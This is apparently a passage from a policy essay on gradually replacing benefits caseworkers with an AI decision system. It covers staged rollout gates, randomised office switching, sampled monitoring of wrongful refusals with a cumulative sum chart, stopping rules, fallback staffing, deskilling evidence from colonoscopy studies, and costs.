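| 3. Rollout | Send awards, while caseworkers decide every claim it would refuse | Rising to 73% | 500, falling to 250 | 12 months, plus 7 for appeals | Switched offices no more than half a point worse than waiting ones, and overpayments within budget | Minister, after an outside audit |
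| 4. Smaller service | The same | 73% | 150 | 12 months | Ending the human check would save at least £10,000 per extra wrongful refusal | Minister, after an outside audit |
| 5. Full replacement | Send refusals too, with sampled checks | 97% | 50 | No end date | Yearly renewal | Minister, after an outside audit |

In shadow mode the AI and the caseworkers decide the same claims, so about 10,000 claims are enough to test the half-point margin if half of their errors fall on the same claims. Re-examining up to 3,000 refusals at two hours each would occupy about 15 people for the three months.

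In the third stage the AI sends only awards, so a claimant is wrongly refused only if both the AI and a caseworker make the mistake. If the AI would wrongly refuse 4% of claims and caseworkers correct half of those refusals, 8,000 people a year are wrongly refused, compared with 16,000 before.

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has worked in a similar way since 2018. Its software approves the eligibility of the simplest visitor visa applications and passes the rest to officers. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the software never refuses anyone, and it assesses simple files for eligibility 87% faster. IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* describes how the department started with applications from China and India, added some partner applications in 2021, and extended the approach to all spouses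 and partners in 2024.

Officers still do the security checks on these applications and make the final decision, so this is a precedent for the third stage but not for closing posts. The department can also fully automate approval for some types of application, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

The workload in the fourth stage requires 150 caseworkers. Fifteen of them continue to decide a random 3% of claims from scratch, the **human benchmark sample**, so that the agency can still compare the AI with people. Another 121 handle the roughly 97,000 other claims that the AI would refuse. About four re-examine decisions, and the remaining ten cover training and absences.

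### Letting offices switch in random order

Suppose the agency has 50 offices with ten caseworkers each, and its engineers can't switch them all at once. If the agency draws the order at random, the rollout also serves as a trial, and it avoids comparing keen offices that switched first with reluctant ones still waiting. Researchers call this a **stepped-wedge** design because a chart of the offices that have switched over time looks like a staircase.

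For the first two months, every office works as before. Ten offices then switch every two months, and the last ten switch at the start of the eleventh month. The agency can compare each office's results before and after its switch, and in most months it can also compare offices that have switched with those still waiting.

The second comparison, with offices still waiting to switch, matters because claims change over the year. Suppose all offices wrongly refuse 4% of claims at the start. In winter the claims get harder, and the rate rises to 5% in the waiting offices and 4.4% in the switched ones. The AI has reduced wrongful refusals by 0.6 percentage points, but a manager who looked only at the switched offices would see the rise from 4% to 4.4% and conclude that the AI had made things worse.

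Published trials don't always account properly for changes in the outcome over time. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found ten completed analyses from 2010 to 2014. Only six reported these changes, and one made no allowance for them.

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* considers this type of trial valid when an organisation has to phase in a change anyway. If the main purpose is to measure the effect and nobody doubts the benefit, making some places wait has no ethical justification. The agency already has to phase in the AI, and *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising the timing of access in a gradual rollout.

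Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, describe a trial in which everyone has received the new treatment by the end, and recommend it particularly where people expect more good than harm. An agency that isn't sure AI will do more good than harm needs to change this standard design so that it has the right to stop after any group of ten offices.

Ideally, offices would also not know their switching date, according to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, though they may need time to prepare. Caseworkers in the waiting offices may fear for their jobs and leave before their office switches. Errors there would then rise, making the AI look better than it is. The agency can limit this by promising no redundancies until the trial is over and by filling gaps in waiting offices with caseworkers from offices that have switched.

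### Watching the AI after the switch

Once all 50 offices have switched, the agency has no waiting offices to compare them with and has to rely on its benchmark sample. IRCC has used a similar sample. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, reports that every day officers received 10% of the applications whose eligibility the software had approved, and decided them without knowing about the approval. The department required 99% agreement between the officers and the software, which met that standard from its launch until at least February 2020.

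IRCC's check covers only the easiest applications, so the benefits agency should draw its sample from all claims. Caseworkers should decide the sampled claims without seeing the AI's decisions, and the AI should decide the same claims without affecting the outcome. Because agreement doesn't show which decisions were right, experienced staff should then re-examine every claim that the caseworker or the AI refused, without knowing which of them refused it.

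The agency wants to notice if the AI's wrongful refusals rise from 4% to 6%, which is 8,000 more a year. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each month and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise within one month, it needs

(1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94))² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 680 claims a month.

That number is enough to show that the AI's error rate has passed 4%, but the rate may have risen because the claims became harder. To show that the AI has become worse than caseworkers, the agency would need about 1,470 claims decided by the AI and another 1,470 decided by caseworkers. If both decide the same claims, and the AI also gets wrong half of the claims that caseworkers get wrong, about 930 are enough. A sample of 1,000 a month, or 3% of all claims, is slightly more than that.

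A running chart can detect smaller rises by adding up the evidence from several months. At a 4% error rate, the AI would wrongly refuse about 40 of the 1,000 claims. Each month the agency subtracts 50 from the actual number of wrong refusals and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. It raises the alarm when the total reaches 10. If the AI wrongly refuses 44, 53, 56 and 55 claims in four successive months, the total is 0, 3, 9 and then 14, so the agency raises the alarm in the fourth month.

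On average, this chart would detect a jump to 6% after about two months and a rise to 5% after about seven. It would give a false alarm less than once in ten years. Statisticians call it a cumulative sum chart, and factories have used such charts since the 1950s.

The sample also has to include enough claims from the groups the agency worries about. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, only 50 of them will be in each month's sample. That is roughly enough to detect a jump in their wrongful refusals from 4% to 13%, but a rise to 6% would take over a year to detect. Adding 180 self-employed claims a month would cut that to three months and occupy about three caseworkers.

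### Why appeals are a poor alarm

Counting appeals takes no extra work, but it is a poor substitute for the sample because it can miss a rise in errors. Suppose the AI sends refusals by itself and its error rate rises from 4% to 6%, so that it wrongly refuses about 670 more people a month. If 2% of them appeal, as in the Robodebt pilot, the agency receives 13 more appeals. If the same share of all refused claimants appealed, the agency would already be getting about 167 appeals a month, and that number could easily vary by 13 through chance.

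The result of each appeal then arrives another six months later. People who don't understand the letter or can't face a hearing never appear in the figures. Hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much.

American states have long checked a random sample of food stamp cases instead. USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. The figure isn't comparable with the agency's 4%, because it counts both overpayments and underpayments and leaves out families who were wrongly refused. But the sampling shows a government can regularly measure errors in a very large benefit without waiting for people to complain.

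### Conditions for stopping

The food stamp rate will soon have an automatic consequence. From October 2027, states with error rates of 6% or more could have to pay part of the benefits themselves, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). The benefits agency should also attach a response to each of its limits before the rollout, for example:

- If the running total reaches 10, no more offices switch and no more posts close until the agency has found the cause.
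- If the AI wrongly refuses at least one percentage point more than caseworkers on the same claims for two months in a row, it goes back one stage.
- If the AI exceeds the limit for one group, caseworkers take over that group's claims.
- If a decision by the AI causes grave harm, the AI stops deciding that kind of claim the same day.
- If fewer than 140 practising caseworkers remain, the agency hires before anyone else leaves.

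The head of casework should be able to stop the AI without anyone else's approval. Restarting it should require approval from both the chief executive and the outside auditor, because neither a busy office nor a promised saving is a good reason to restart a faulty system.

### Who could take the work back

An agency can go back a stage only if enough trained people are available. Suppose hiring takes three months and training six, while a former caseworker who moved to another public job needs a month to return and catch up. A real agency should use its own figures. About 33,300 claims arrive each month, and each caseworker decides about 67.

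If the AI stops completely, 150 caseworkers decide 10,000 claims in the first month and another 23,300 join the queue. If 200 former colleagues then return, the 350 caseworkers decide 23,300 claims a month, and the queue still grows by 10,000 a month for the next eight months.

| Caseworkers kept | Former caseworkers who return | Queue when new recruits are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 270,000 |
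| 150 | None | 210,000 |
| 150 | 100 | 157,000 |
| 150 | 200 | 103,000 |

Even the best of these leaves a queue equal to three months of claims. To keep the queue below six weeks' worth, about 307 of the 350 people who left would have to return, which is hardly realistic. The agency therefore also needs a way to make provisional payments to people in the queue, and a contract that lets it switch back to the previous version of the AI. Canada's Phoenix pay system had no comparable fallback once the old pay advisers had left.

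A complete stop is the worst case. If the AI wrongly refuses too many people but its awards are sound, only the refusals need to go to caseworkers. An agency in the fourth stage already has caseworkers deciding all of those claims, but an agency in the fifth stage would need 125 people for that work and has 50.

Once a year, the agency should rehearse the return to staff by turning the AI off in five offices for a week. Staff might discover, for example, that nobody renewed the licence for the old case-management screens, and the agency could then fix this before a crisis.

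### Turnover, redeployment and redundancy

Not replacing people who leave is the gentlest way to cut posts, and the agency can stop at any time by hiring again, but it is slow. If 10% of caseworkers leave each year, going from 500 to 150 takes more than eleven years. The agency also can't choose who leaves, and may lose its most experienced people to retirement.

Redeployment is faster and the easiest to reverse, if the new job comes with a right of recall. It saves the government money only if the other office had a vacancy to fill, and that office may resist giving people back. Redundancy saves money soonest but is the hardest to undo, because former caseworkers find other jobs and some won't want to return to an employer that dismissed them.

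The plan uses voluntary departures, redeployment and redundancy in order of how easily each can be reversed. During the 12-month rollout, about 50 caseworkers leave voluntarily and 200 move to other public jobs with a right of recall. About 15 more leave while the agency waits for the last appeals. That leaves around 85 redundancies out of 350 closed posts, and the agency makes none of them until it has 19 months of evidence.

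### Whether people lose the skill

A right to recall staff is of little use if they have forgotten how to do the work. The best-known evidence on this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months afterwards.

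Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations, compared with 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't eliminate the fall, but the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

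The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and his co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating".

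A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest any loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

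The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one, because its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third study, is more optimistic. In that study, doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over three years, but the doctors may also have improved through ordinary experience.

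These doctors all kept doing examinations, whereas a redeployed caseworker might not decide a claim for two years, so the loss could well be greater for caseworkers. In a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate checks of how well people do with and without it. Bringing each of the 200 redeployed caseworkers back for two weeks a year would cost about £340,000 in pay.

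The benchmark sample provides the separate check, because it shows how often caseworkers make mistakes by themselves. But if caseworkers lose practice and their rate of wrongful refusals rises from 4% to 6%, an AI with a rate of 5.5% will look like an improvement. The agency should therefore compare the AI with the original 4% as well as with its current staff.

### New models and new laws

Three years after the AI passes the gates, the agency will be using a different version. A new model, new instructions, a new document reader or a cheaper reasoning setting can all change its decisions. If a new version decides more than one in 1,000 of the agency's stored claims differently, a rate that would change 400 decisions a year, the new version should run in shadow mode on live claims while the old one keeps working. Once it meets the standard, it can replace the old version at the stage that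 version had reached.

This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available long enough, so the agency should write an overlap of at least three months into the contract. Otherwise caseworkers would have to approve every decision until the new version had passed, and 150 people can't approve 400,000 decisions a year.

Tests of the human checks also go out of date. Srivastava counts a safeguard test for at most 180 days and lets a newer failure cancel an earlier pass. Nobody has tested that limit in the field either, but planting mistakes in caseworkers' queues twice a year seems reasonable, even if the software hasn't changed.

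A new law is harder, because the known answers to the stored claims may now be wrong. If parliament only raises the rates, the agency can recalculate old claims and test the AI on those. If it changes who qualifies, no past claims show the right answer. Caseworkers should decide the affected claims at first, while the AI works in shadow mode. If the change affects 10% of claims, this takes about 50 caseworkers, and the agency would have to recall some of them from other jobs.

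### Whether the retained staff use up the savings

A finance director could object that an agency with 150 caseworkers, an outside auditor and a monthly sample is paying for an AI as well as much of its old payroll. Closing 450 posts would save £20m a year and closing 350 would save £15.6m, so keeping the extra 100 people costs £4.4m a year, or 22% of the possible saving.

Delaying the job cuts costs more than keeping the extra staff. If the AI is sound, closing 450 posts at once would save £100m over five years, while the plan would save about £57m before redundancy pay. Of the difference, £30m comes from the first 25 months, while the agency is collecting evidence, and £13m comes from keeping 100 more people.

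The plan is an expensive way to protect against an unsound AI, and it isn't always worth the money. If an unsound AI would cost the agency £150m after immediate closures but only £10m under the plan, the plan is better when the AI has more than about a 23% chance of being unsound. That threshold rises to about 26% if the calculation includes the earlier estimates of what claimants would gain from faster decisions and lose from a bad system.

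The last 100 caseworkers are much better value. They decide the claims that the AI would refuse, and if they correct half of its mistakes, they prevent 8,000 wrongful refusals a year at a cost of about £560 each. Even if they grew careless and corrected only one mistake in ten, each refusal prevented would cost about £2,800, well below the £10,000 in the fourth gate.

If an AI were good enough to pass the fourth gate, a minister could make a good case for closing the last 100 posts. Assuming caseworkers still corrected half of its mistakes, the AI would pass once it wrongly refused no more than about 0.2% of claims, roughly a twentieth of the caseworkers' original rate. The minister would still have to explain who would decide 270,000 waiting claims if the AI stopped.
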